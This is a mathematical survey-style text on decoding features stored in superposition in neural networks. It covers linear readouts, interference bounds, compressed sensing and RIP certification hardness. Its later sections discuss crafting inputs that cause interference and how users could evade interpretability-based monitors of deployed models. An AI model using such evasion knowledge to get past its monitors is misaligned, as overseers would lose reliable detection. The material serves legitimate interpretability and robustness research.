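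A neuron in the next layer computes σ(⟨b_i, x⟩ + β_i), where β_i is a bias and σ is an activation function such as the ReLU. Suppose its output is positive exactly when feature i is present. If σ never decreases, a larger output can come only from a larger inner product. Every input with the feature must then have a larger ⟨b_i, x⟩ than every input without it, so a threshold on the linear readout would also detect the feature. Adding a bias and a monotone activation function therefore does not improve the rate at which d must grow, though it may improve the constant. Garg and colleagues leave two-layer decoders as an open direction.

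This is consistent with the ReLU's success in the antipodal pair, because the R² near 1 was an average over inputs. A uniform guarantee for k = 2 must also cover the rare inputs on which both features are active, and the pair fails on those.

For k = 1, the ReLU helps even in the worst case. It reads the antipodal pair exactly, and Shi and colleagues show the same for three directions at 120 degrees in a plane. When one feature is active with any positive value z, the other two each get a reading of −z/2, which the ReLU sets to zero.

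This works because all the overlaps are negative. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can have no positive overlaps, which is 8,192 in the running case. With a million features, some interference must be positive, and the ReLU does not remove it without a negative bias. On typical inputs, positive and negative interference largely cancel. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that when the directions are random, d of order k log m suffices for any one fixed set of active features.

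### An exact test for binary features

The bounds so far concern the best possible design. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test of how many active features a ReLU readout can handle for a particular set of directions. The features are binary, and the readout is the toy model's, ReLU(⟨a_i, x⟩ + β_i). It must be positive exactly when feature i is active, for every combination of at most k active features.

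Let P_k(i) be the sum of the k largest positive overlaps of a_i with other directions, and let N_{k−1}(i) be the sum of the sizes of its k − 1 most negative overlaps. When feature i is inactive, its linear reading can be as high as P_k(i). When it is active, k − 1 others can be active too, and the reading can be as low as ‖a_i‖² − N_{k−1}(i). A suitable bias exists exactly when the second number is larger than the first, that is, when

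P_k(i) + N_{k−1}(i) < ‖a_i‖²

for every feature i. A computer can check this by calculating all the overlaps and sorting them for each feature, without searching through combinations. For a million features that means about 500 billion overlaps, which is a large calculation but a straightforward one.

In the running case, the test allows a slightly larger k than cumulative coherence did. A union bound over all choices of six positive and five negative overlaps shows that random directions pass at k = 6 with overwhelming probability. They fail at k = 8, because the absolute values of a typical direction's eight largest positive and seven most negative overlaps sum to about 1.06. The largest k that passes is therefore 6 or 7.

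Choosing the bias freely helps the polynomial construction much more. None of its overlaps is negative, so interference can only raise a reading, and we can set the threshold just below 1. The test then requires 3k/64 < 1, which allows 21 active features instead of 10.

The test also has a simpler approximate form. Let k′ be the largest k for which every direction's k − 1 largest overlaps, ignoring signs, add up to less than 1. For unit vectors, this condition is M_{k−1} < 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the true limit is at least ⌊k′/2⌋ and at most k′, so cumulative coherence determines the limit to within a factor of about two.

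They then apply this to matrices whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers. For m ≥ d ≥ 100, with probability at least 90%,

½ √(d/ln(40m²)) ≤ k′ ≤ (3/2) √(5d),

with the lower limit rounded down and the upper limit rounded up. Support recovery therefore works for k up to order √(d/log m), which matches the upper bound of Garg and colleagues. The constants are loose. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the theorem places k′ between 5 and 215, which guarantees only two active features, whereas the direct calculation above gives six or seven.

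Equiangular tight frames do better. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find that when m > d + 1, k′ equals 1/μ rounded up, and the true limit is half of k′, rounded down. Since these frames meet the Welch bound, 1/μ is at least √d, so the limit is of order √d with no logarithmic factor. No equiangular tight frame has a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, but the formula would give a limit of 32 at those sizes.

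The factor of one half comes from the signs of the overlaps. In an equiangular tight frame with m > d + 1, all but at most one direction have roughly as many positive overlaps as negative ones. An adversary can then use k positive overlaps to raise a reading or k − 1 negative ones to lower one, so the test becomes (2k − 1)μ < 1.

A regular simplex, with m = d + 1 and every overlap equal to −1/d, avoids half of this problem because no combination can raise the reading of an inactive feature above 0. The test therefore requires only (k − 1)/d < 1, which allows up to d active features. It fails only when all d + 1 features are active and their vectors cancel. The antipodal pair is the case d = 1, and the three directions at 120 degrees are the case d = 2. The tradeoff for this high limit is that a simplex stores only one more feature than there are dimensions.

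The √d limit for larger equiangular tight frames is consistent with the lower bound of Garg and colleagues. Such a frame has at most d(d + 1)/2 directions, so log m is at most about 2 log d. When k is of order √d, log(m/k) is at most a constant multiple of log k, so the two logarithms in the lower bound cancel up to that constant. With exponentially many features, log(m/k) would be much larger than log k, so k would have to fall below order √d.

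## What does a linear readout achieve on typical inputs?

In the running example, eight active features can cause an error of more than 1/2 in a reading, but only if they are the eight, out of a million, that overlap most with a particular probe. When the active features have no special relation to the probe, most of the interference cancels, and the same readout works with about 30 active features.

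### Why typical interference grows with √k

When the representation vectors are random unit vectors and each serves as its own probe, the error in reading feature i is again the sum of z_j ⟨a_i, a_j⟩ over the other active features. Each overlap ⟨a_i, a_j⟩ has mean zero and mean square 1/d. The overlaps of different directions with a_i are independent, so when we square the sum, the cross terms average to zero. The mean squared error is therefore the sum of z_j²/d, which is at most k/d when k features are active and no value exceeds 1 in size.

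The typical interference is therefore at most √(k/d). For 30 active features in 4,096 dimensions, this bound is 0.086, whereas the coherence certificate kμ allows an error of 3.6. Doubling the number of active features doubles kμ but multiplies the typical interference by only 1.4.

An observer who reads a million features also makes a million errors, and a few of them will be several times the typical size. Vompa bounds the largest with a version of Hoeffding's inequality. For one feature,

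P(|error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)),

and the union bound multiplies the right side by m. Setting the result equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for d gives, when there is no noise,

d ≥ 2k ln(2m/δ)/ε².

The required number of dimensions now grows linearly with the number of active features, k. With k = 30, ε = 1/2 and δ = 10%, the formula gives about 4,035 dimensions, while the uniform formula 4k² ln m/ε² gives about 199,000. The running case therefore allows 30 active features at 10% failure. This limit falls slowly as δ shrinks, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. It is 26 features at 1% failure and 18 at one in a million.

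Vompa compared the theory with simulations of up to 24 active features, 4,096 total features and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials per setting. A normal approximation to the interference came close to the observed failure rate as failures became rarer. Under that approximation, about 36 features can be active at a 10% failure rate in the running example, so the proven limit of 30 is only slightly conservative.

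Noise reduces the number of active features the readout can tolerate. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate of the activation vector adds error with variance σ² to each reading, about as much as dσ² additional active features would. At σ = 0.05, that is about ten features.

Weakly active features are a more serious problem. To separate active features from inactive ones, a threshold must lie above the largest error on an inactive feature and below the weakest active value minus the error on that value. Suppose the weakest active feature has value 0.3 and the others may be as large as 1. If we allow the same error on active and inactive features, the tolerance falls from 0.5 to 0.15, and the formula then gives a limit of only two active features at 10% failure.

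### What the probability refers to

Vompa's result assumes that the set of active features is fixed before the directions are drawn at random. The values of the active features may also be random, as long as they do not depend on the directions. For any one set of 30 features, at most 10% of draws fail. This is not a uniform guarantee, which would require a single draw to work for every set of 30.

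A trained network has only one set of directions, so we need to turn a statement about most draws of the directions into one about most inputs for a single draw. Suppose the active sets come from a distribution that does not depend on the directions. With 18 active features, the failure probability averaged over both directions and active sets is at most one in a million. By Markov's inequality, at most one in a thousand draws of the directions can fail on more than a thousandth of the inputs. Even for the remaining draws, the failures may include a very large number of combinations of active features.

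The number of active features can also vary. If features are active independently and 20 are active on average, more than 30 are active on about 1.3% of inputs. Counting all of those inputs as failures and adding the chance of failure on the rest gives a total chance of failure below 2%.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues instead fix the directions and let only the input vary. Each feature is active independently with probability k/m, so k is now the expected number of active features. Their readout, like the toy model's, applies a ReLU after adding a bias, and the bias subtracts both 1/2 and the average interference for that feature. For unit vectors that form a tight frame, the readout finds exactly the active features with probability at least 1 − δ if

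k ≤ d · (1/(8 ln(2m/δ)) − μ/6).

When μ is far below 1/log m, the first term dominates and k can be of order d/log m. With ε = 1/2, that term gives the same limit as Vompa's formula.

The random directions of the running case nearly form a tight frame, but their coherence μ is too high for this theorem. At δ = 10%, the first term in the brackets is 0.0074 and μ/6 is about 0.02, so the right side is negative. It would be positive only if μ were below 0.045. This is a limitation of the proof, which uses Bernstein's inequality and allows for the largest overlap in every reading.

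| Guarantee | Directions | Active features | Limit in the running case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative coherence | Fixed, with known overlaps | Every combination of k | 5 |
| Vompa | Random | One set, fixed in advance | 30, at 10% failure |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | Fixed, nearly tight, low coherence | Random and independent | None, because μ is too large |

Subtracting the average interference matters most when the overlaps share a sign. In the polynomial construction, two different polynomials agree at about one point on average, so the average overlap is 1/64 and k active features produce an average interference of k/64. For random directions, the typical interference is only √k/64. With 16 active features, the interference is 0.25 for the polynomial construction and about 0.06 for random directions. Without a suitable bias to subtract the average, an arrangement that does better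 in the worst case can therefore do worse on typical inputs.

### Explained variance and detection

The same linear readout can look nearly useless or nearly perfect, depending on the metric. When features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a linear readout can explain at most d/m of a feature's variance on average, which is 0.4% in the running case.

Shi and colleagues derive this limit from the rank of a matrix. With the mean subtracted from every feature, a linear readout of all m features has the form Mz, where M = BᵀA, and its errors are (M − I)z. If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance v, the expected total squared error is v times the sum of the squared entries of M − I.

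Since M has rank at most d, at least m − d mutually orthogonal unit vectors u satisfy Mu = 0. For each of them, (M − I)u = −u, which has length 1. The squared lengths of (M − I)u, added up over a full orthonormal basis, equal the sum of the squared entries of M − I, so that sum is at least m − d. The total variance of the features is mv, and therefore

average R² ≤ 1 − (m − d)v/(mv) = d/m.

For the antipodal pair, which has two features in one dimension, the limit is 1/2, as found earlier. The limit on the average R² also holds when uncorrelated features have unequal variances, because rescaling a feature doesn't change its R². Individual features can exceed the limit only if others fall below it. For example, 4,096 features could have an R² of 1 if all the rest had 0.

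Reading each feature along its own direction does far worse than this limit. With 30 features active on average, the typical squared error of one reading is 30/4,096, so the errors of a million readings add up to about 7,300. The total variance of the features is only about 30, so R² is about −243, much worse than always guessing the mean. Multiplying every reading by 1/245 raises R² to 0.4%, but only by shrinking all the readings almost to zero, including those of active features.

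Detection works because each of those million errors is small. A reading is close to 1 when the feature is active and close to 0 when it is inactive, with a typical error of 0.086 in both cases. A threshold at 1/2 is therefore almost six standard deviations from both 0 and 1. Rounding each reading to 0 or 1 at this threshold raises R² to about 0.9999. The d/m limit does not apply to the rounded readings because thresholding is not linear.

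The number of false alarms is roughly m times the chance that interference alone exceeds the threshold. Under the normal approximation, with a threshold at 1/2, this gives:

| Active features k | Worst-case allowance kμ | Typical interference √(k/d) | False alarms per input | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.6 | 0.086 | 0.003 | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 6 | 0.110 | 3 | 94% |
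| 100 | 12 | 0.156 | 690 | 13% |
| 200 | 24 | 0.221 | 11,800 | 1.6% |

As the number of active features k rises from 30 to 100, the readout goes from almost no false alarms to several for each correct detection. This change is hard to see in the accuracy. At k = 100, the readout still classifies 99.93% of features correctly, but always answering "absent" would score 99.99%.

A higher threshold helps when features are this rare. At k = 100, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts false alarms from 690 per input to fewer than one, but the readout then misses about five of the 100 active features. The same tradeoff applies when monitoring a single feature over many inputs. If that feature is active on one input in a million and about 100 others are active on each input, a threshold of 0.5 gives roughly 690 false alarms for every real occurrence.

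### When features occur together

The features in a text are far from independent. Dependence alone does not invalidate Vompa's bound, which holds for any fixed set of active features, including features that constantly occur together. But it does change how errors are distributed. If a common combination of features interferes badly with a probe, the reading is wrong on every input containing that combination, and collecting more of those inputs does not average out the error.

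Feature directions also adapt to correlations during training. In Elhage and colleagues' 2022 toy models, correlated features tended to become orthogonal when the network had enough capacity. With less capacity, the network placed them close together, and with less still, it kept only their principal component, storing features a and b as (a + b)/√2. Features that rarely occurred together were more likely to have directions with negative overlap. These arrangements reduce interference on common combinations of features, but readings may be poor on unusual ones.

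Interference can supply part of a correct reading. Suppose two features always have equal values on typical inputs, and a network stores both in one dimension with a_1 = a_2 = 1/√2. Reading feature 1 along its own direction gives (z_1 + z_2)/2, which equals z_1 exactly, but half of that reading is interference from feature 2. If feature 1 then appears with value 1 and feature 2 is absent, both readings are 1/2.

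Prieto and colleagues give the general version. Suppose the covariance matrix of the m feature values has rank at most d, meaning that the values, once centered, vary along at most d independent directions. The best linear autoencoder then makes AᵀA the projection onto those directions and reconstructs every feature exactly. The interference in reading feature i is (1 − ‖a_i‖²) z_i, which is proportional to the feature's own value. The d/m limit does not apply, because it requires uncorrelated features.

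This solution also needs smaller weights, so weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours it. The squared lengths of its representation vectors add up to d, compared with about m when every feature has a vector of length 1 and a ReLU removes the interference. In a small experiment with 12 features correlated in a cycle, a ReLU network with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network would. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in antipodal pairs.

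In Prieto and colleagues' experiment on Wikipedia text, each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a chunk of 20 lines or paragraphs. In a model with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words reached an R² of 0.5 with a linear decoder, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder to reach it.

"Beatles" and the band members' surnames were among the words that depended on context. Their R² was above 0.5 on held-out text but close to zero when each word appeared alone. In 81% of the held-out samples containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed most of the false signal.

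A readout that works this way measures the context as well as the word. It scores well on text resembling the training data but may miss the word in an unfamiliar setting. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", which a reader can understand without the usual association between Christmas and December. Prieto and colleagues used a simple autoencoder and do not fully explain when a network will exploit interference rather than filter it out.

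### Inputs chosen to cause interference

An adversary can make many small overlaps add up. Suppose they can change every feature value, as long as the vector of changes has length at most η. To move the reading of feature i as far as possible, they change each feature in proportion to its overlap with a_i. The reading then moves by η times the square root of the sum of squared overlaps. In the running case that sum is about 244, so the reading moves by about 15.6η.

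A change of length 0.032 in the feature vector is therefore enough to move a reading by 1/2. Spread over a million features, this change alters each by about 0.00003, and its length is 0.6% of that of a feature vector with 30 entries equal to 1. The changed vector is no longer sparse, so guarantees for k-sparse inputs do not cover it. The layers that compute the features determine whether real text or pixels can produce this pattern of changes.

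Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in their toy models in 2022, changing inputs by up to 10% of the average input length. The models' vulnerability to these changes more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how far superposition in practice explains adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer.

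Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. In toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability to adversarial examples, except for a dip where the features formed antipodal pairs. Conversely, training the models on adversarial examples reduced the number of features per dimension. In the models they compared, average interference was about twice as high without this training.

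Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately at the same sparsity. They take this as a sign of less superposition and see no other explanation, but activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) provides a more controlled test. In its artificial task, each input coordinate is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The correct answer can be recomputed after an attack, so only genuine errors are counted. A linear network compresses the input to d dimensions, fewer than the number of classes, and then scores each class with a probe.

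To make the network choose class t over class s, the most effective small attack changes the evidence for each class c in proportion to

⟨a_c, b_t − b_s⟩.

Without overlaps, only the evidence for s and t would change. Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with attacks found by a standard search that repeatedly adjusts the input to increase the network's error. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual attacks was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. It was about zero with random directions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

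The same experiment helps explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With a strong cyclic correlation among the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. Correlations that help researchers predict a network's geometry can also help attackers predict it.

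Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the final class scores. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For ten classes, the correlation between predicted and observed changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. For 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

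Attacks on the image classifiers still succeeded at the larger widths, so superposition among the classes cannot be the only cause of the vulnerability. The strongest result also comes from a poor classifier, the two-dimensional one, which was 59% accurate on unmodified images, compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional one. Stevinson and colleagues show that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability in the artificial task, but they do not claim that it is necessary. Their image experiments concern known classes in the final layer. For the unknown features of earlier layers, researchers would first have to estimate the directions.

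### Choosing a guarantee for the task

Typical-case reasoning suits questions about averages. A researcher measuring how often a topic appears in a large collection of text can tolerate occasional errors, and can correct the count if they know the false-alarm and miss rates. Typical-case reasoning is also adequate for finding inputs to study more closely, because a false alarm mainly wastes the researcher's time.

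Typical-case performance can be enough for monitoring a deployed model if nobody is trying to evade the monitor and the inputs resemble those used to test it. The error rates should come from test data, because formulas that assume random directions and independent features don't describe the deployed model. If the mix of topics or languages changes, different features may occur together, so the error rates need to be measured again.

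If users can search for inputs on which the monitor fails, its average error rate is a poor predictor of its error rate on the inputs they find. The guarantee has to cover every input they could produce. A uniform guarantee for k-sparse inputs is enough only if users cannot activate more than k features, even weakly.

Claims that something never happens are the hardest to prove. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a model's features would help show that the model will never deliberately deceive its users, because researchers could then make claims about every feature. Such a claim must also hold for every input the model might receive. A readout that misses a feature on one input in a thousand could be excellent for estimating how often the feature occurs, but it could not show that the feature never occurs.

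## What does the restricted isometry property guarantee, and can it be checked?

A linear readout applies the same probe to every input. A decoder that knows all the representation vectors can also search for a small set of features whose vectors add up to the activation vector. Compressed sensing is the study of when such a search succeeds. It grew out of work in 2004 by Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho on reconstructing signals from fewer measurements than they have entries. *Compressed Sensing* (Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner, 2010) mentions reports of using it to record diagnostic-quality MRI images in a seventh of the usual time.

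In a network, the unknown signal is the vector of feature values z, and the measurements are the d coordinates of x = Az. An engineer building a scanner can choose A, but training has already fixed a network's A.

### When the sparse solution is unique

Suppose two different k-sparse vectors z and z′ produce the same activation vector x. Then A(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. Conversely, any nonzero 2k-sparse vector that A maps to zero is the difference of two k-sparse vectors that produce the same activation vector. So x determines every k-sparse z exactly when A maps no nonzero 2k-sparse vector to zero, which means that any 2k representation vectors are linearly independent.

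The three directions at 120 degrees sum to zero, so they meet this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2. For example, the feature values (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) map to the same point. If feature values cannot be negative, the second vector cannot occur, which is why two of the three colours could be present in the earlier example.

Random directions do very well by this standard. Any 4,096 of them are linearly independent with probability 1, so in the running case x determines z for up to 2,048 active features. But Donoho and Tanner (2005) point out in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* that finding z generally requires trying possible groups of k columns until one fits. With a million features and k = 30, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴⁷ such groups.

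### Basis pursuit

Basis pursuit avoids this search. Among all vectors z′ with Az′ = x, it finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, Σ|z′_i|. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently even when it is large.

A small example shows why the sum of absolute values favours sparse answers. Take a_1 = (1, 0), a_2 = (0, 1) and a_3 = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose only feature 3 is active, with value 1. Then x = (0.6, 0.8), and the vectors that fit x are

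(0.6(1 − t), 0.8(1 − t), t) for any number t.

The sum of absolute values is 1.4|1 − t| + |t|, which is smallest at t = 1, the true answer. Minimising the sum of squares instead gives t = ½, where all three features appear active. Linear readouts along the three directions give 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

Basis pursuit can also fail. If features 1 and 2 are active with values 0.6 and 0.8, x is the same as before, so basis pursuit again returns feature 3 alone.

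Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, state an exact condition for success in terms of the null space of A, the set of vectors h with Ah = 0. Basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector if and only if, for each nonzero h in the null space, the k largest absolute values |h_i| add up to less than half of Σ|h_i|. In the example, the null space consists of the multiples of (0.6, 0.8, −1). The largest absolute value is 1/2.4 = 42% of the total and the two largest together are 75%, so basis pursuit always recovers one active feature but not always two.

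### The restricted isometry property and Candès's theorem

The null space condition covers noiseless, exactly sparse inputs. Much of compressed sensing relies on a stronger condition that also controls the effect of noise. A matrix A has the restricted isometry property (RIP) of order k with constant δ_k < 1 if

(1 − δ_k)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖z‖²

for every k-sparse z, where δ_k is the smallest number that works. An equivalent definition uses the k × k matrix of inner products among any k representation vectors: all its eigenvalues must lie between 1 − δ_k and 1 + δ_k. For unit-length vectors, δ_1 = 0 and δ_2 equals the coherence μ. Higher orders control whole groups of directions, which coherence does not.

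If δ_2k is below 1, A cannot map a nonzero 2k-sparse vector to zero, so k-sparse solutions are unique. Efficient recovery needs a stronger condition. *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing* (Candès, 2008) proved that if δ_2k < √2 − 1, or about 0.414, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector exactly.

The proof first shows that RIP limits inner products. Let u and v be k-sparse vectors of length 1 with no active feature in common. Then u + v and u − v are 2k-sparse with squared length 2, and

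⟨Au, Av⟩ = ¼(‖A(u + v)‖² − ‖A(u − v)‖²) ≤ ¼(2(1 + δ_2k) − 2(1 − δ_2k)) = δ_2k.

Two separate groups of k features therefore produce nearly orthogonal vectors, whatever the values within each group.

Let h be the difference between the basis pursuit solution and the true z, so Ah = 0. Let S be the set of k features that may be nonzero in z. The sum of absolute values is no larger for the solution than for z, so the sum of absolute values of h's entries is no larger outside S than inside it.

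Next, sort the entries outside S by size and cut them into blocks T_1, T_2, … of k entries each. No entry of a block exceeds the average size in the block before it. The lengths of the blocks from T_2 onwards therefore add up to at most the length of h on S. Write h_W for the part of h on S and T_1 together. It is 2k-sparse, and since Ah = 0, its image must cancel the images of the later blocks. The bound on inner products then gives

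(1 − δ_2k)‖h_W‖² ≤ ‖Ah_W‖² ≤ √2 δ_2k ‖h_W‖².

If δ_2k is below √2 − 1, then √2 δ_2k is less than 1 − δ_2k, and the inequality can hold only if h_W = 0. The entries of h in later blocks are no larger in magnitude than those in T_1, so they are also zero, and the recovery is exact.

Later work raised the constant. Cai and Zhang proved that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector if δ_2k < 1/√2 (about 0.707) or if δ_k < 1/3, as reported in *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (Weed, 2017). Neither bound can be raised, because above each one there are matrices for which basis pursuit misses some k-sparse vector.

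### Noise and faint features

Suppose that x = Az + e, where the noise e has length at most η, and that z may have many small entries besides its k largest. Basis pursuit then looks for the smallest sum of absolute values among vectors with ‖Az′ − x‖ ≤ η. Under the same condition on δ_2k, the solution ẑ satisfies

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ C_0 τ/√k + C_1 η,

where τ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries of z outside the k largest. The constants depend only on δ_2k. At δ_2k = 0.2, the proof gives C_0 ≈ 4.2 and C_1 ≈ 8.5.

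With 30 features at value 1 and 1,000 at 0.001, τ is 1. The error from the faint features is then at most about 0.8, measured over the whole vector. This guarantee is useful because the 30 main features give z a length of 5.5.

The guarantee is much weaker against noise in every coordinate. Independent noise with standard deviation 0.05 has a length of about 3.2 in 4,096 dimensions, so the error bound is 8.5 times that, or about 27, which is several times the length of z. The bound covers the worst noise of a given length, and random noise usually causes far less error.

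The theorem's error bound is also too large to be useful against the earlier attack that spreads tiny changes over a million feature values. The absolute values of these changes add up to about 26, so the bound is about 20.

### Why random directions satisfy RIP

A random matrix A preserves the length of a single fixed vector z well. If the entries of A are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/d, then ‖Az‖² is an average of d independent terms. For the usual distributions, the probability that it differs from ‖z‖² by a fraction δ or more is at most about 2 exp(−cdδ²) for some constant c.

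RIP requires this for infinitely many vectors at once, but a finite list is enough. The unit-length vectors supported on one group of k features form a sphere in k dimensions. About 9ᵏ well-spread points cover it finely enough that if A roughly preserves the length of each point, it does so for the whole sphere. There are at most (em/k)ᵏ groups of k features. By the union bound, the chance of failure anywhere is at most

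2 exp(k ln(9em/k) − cdδ²),

so d of order k log(m/k)/δ² suffices. The logarithm comes from counting the groups.

Wang, Berthet and Plan (2016), in *Average-case hardness of RIP certification*, prove this with c = 1/256 for Gaussian entries. A million features then need about 17,000 dimensions for the formula to guarantee δ_2 < 1/√2, which covers only one active feature. The growth rate is right, but the constant is far too pessimistic for the formula to be useful in 4,096 dimensions.

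Blanchard and colleagues derive much tighter bounds from the known distribution of the eigenvalues of Gaussian matrices. Their formulas describe the limit of large matrices. Applied to the running case, they put δ_2k below √2 − 1 for up to four active features and below 1/√2 for up to 11. Numerical searches on matrices with 200 or 400 rows found constants more than half as large as these bounds, so the bounds cannot be tightened much. A proof that relies on RIP can therefore guarantee recovery for only a small number of active features in the running case.

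### The Donoho–Tanner thresholds

Basis pursuit itself works far beyond 11 active features. To find its limit, Donoho and Tanner analysed the geometry of the problem directly. The vectors whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1 form a shape called a cross-polytope, which in three dimensions is an octahedron. Each choice of k features, with a sign for each, corresponds to one face, which is a corner if k = 1, an edge if k = 2, and so on. Multiplying by A flattens the shape into d dimensions. Basis pursuit recovers the vectors that belong to a face if and only if that face still lies on the surface after flattening.

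In the three-direction example, the octahedron becomes a hexagon. All six corners remain, so one active feature is always recoverable. Only six of the 12 edges remain, and the lost edges include the one for positive values of features 1 and 2.

For Gaussian matrices with m much larger than d, Donoho and Tanner found two thresholds. Basis pursuit recovers all but a vanishing fraction of the choices of k features and signs if k is below about

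d/(2 ln(m/d)),

and every choice if k is below about

d/(2e ln(m/(d√π))).

In the running case, the first formula gives 373 active features and the second gives 153. Donoho and Tanner warn that the second formula overestimates the true threshold and converges to it slowly. Solving their underlying equations for d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000 gives about 107. The columns of a Gaussian matrix of this size vary in length by only about 1%, so the figures should be similar for random unit directions.

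| Method in the running case | Guarantee | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout, error up to ½ | Every set, from coherence | 4 |
| Linear readout, error up to ½ | One set fixed in advance, 10% failure | 30 |
| Basis pursuit, exact | Every set, from RIP bounds | 4 to 11 |
| Basis pursuit, exact | Every set, Donoho–Tanner | about 107 |
| Basis pursuit, exact | Most sets, Donoho–Tanner | about 373 |
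| Exhaustive search, exact | Every set | 2,048 |

Basis pursuit handles about 25 times as many active features as the linear readout if the guarantee must cover every set of active features, and about 12 times as many if it must cover only most sets. The Donoho–Tanner thresholds assume activations without noise, which favours basis pursuit in this comparison. Blanchard and colleagues call RIP "dramatically weaker" than this kind of analysis for Gaussian matrices, but note that RIP applies to many other matrices and algorithms and also provides stability to noise.

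Using these figures also requires a decoder that solves the optimisation problem. The figures don't establish whether sparse autoencoders or the layers of a network come close to doing so.

### Why low coherence proves much less

Coherence is easy to compute, so one might hope to derive RIP from it. Gershgorin's circle theorem makes this possible. Each eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix lies within some row's sum of absolute off-diagonal entries from that row's diagonal entry. For the inner products among k unit vectors, the diagonal entries are 1 and each row has k − 1 others, none larger than μ in size. Therefore

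δ_k ≤ (k − 1)μ.

The random directions in the running case have μ = 0.116, so (2k − 1)μ stays below 1/√2 only up to k = 3. The polynomial construction, with μ = 3/64, reaches k = 8. By the Welch bound, this method cannot go past k = 23 for any arrangement of a million directions in 4,096 dimensions. In general, it works only for k up to a constant multiple of √d, whereas random matrices satisfy RIP for k up to order d/log m.

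The obstacle lies in the polynomial construction itself, not just in the proof. Adding each of the field's 64 constants to any polynomial p gives 64 polynomials whose graphs together cover every pair (x, y) exactly once, so their vectors add up to a vector with 1/8 in every coordinate. If another polynomial q differs from p by more than a constant, its 64 shifts form a separate set of features with the same sum. The two sets therefore produce the same activation vector when all their features have value 1.

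No decoder can tell these two sets apart, even though the coherence is less than half that of random directions. Uniqueness fails at k = 64, which is exactly √d, whereas with random directions it holds up to k = 2,048. An arrangement can therefore be better than random for every pair of directions but much worse for large groups.

Mathematicians call this limit the square-root bottleneck, because it has also held back attempts to construct RIP matrices without randomness. According to *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020), the only known construction to exceed it is a 2011 one by Bourgain and others, which reaches k of order d^(1/2+ε) for some small ε > 0.

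### Checking a given matrix

*Recovery Guarantees*, a TU Berlin text on sparse recovery, says Candès's theorem is appealing because you can check RIP once and then recover every sparse signal. But nobody knows how to do that check for a large matrix. Computing δ_k from its definition requires finding the eigenvalues for every group of k columns.

*Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) proves that it is NP-hard to decide, given a matrix, a number k and some δ between 0 and 1, whether the matrix satisfies RIP of order k with constant δ. This means that a fast algorithm that works for all matrices would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to verify. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

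Their proof starts from another NP-hard problem, deciding whether an integer matrix has k linearly dependent columns. If it does, RIP fails for any δ < 1. Otherwise, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix of any k columns may be tiny, but it cannot fall below a known positive limit. If the matrix is scaled and δ is set just below 1, a test for RIP would therefore detect linear dependence. Tillmann and Pfetsch independently proved that computing δ_k and computing the corresponding constant for the null space condition are both NP-hard.

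These proofs require a δ extremely close to 1, while the recovery theorems require 0.4 or 0.7. They also leave open whether an approximate answer is easy to get. *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property* (2014) shows that approximate certification is hard if the small-set expansion hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about graphs, is true.

Weed removed that assumption. For every δ between 0 and 1, there are constants λ_1 and λ_2, both above 1, such that it is NP-hard to distinguish matrices that satisfy RIP with (k, δ) from matrices that fail even the weaker requirement (k/λ_1, λ_2δ). So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can approximate δ_k, or the largest k for a given δ, to within factors arbitrarily close to 1.

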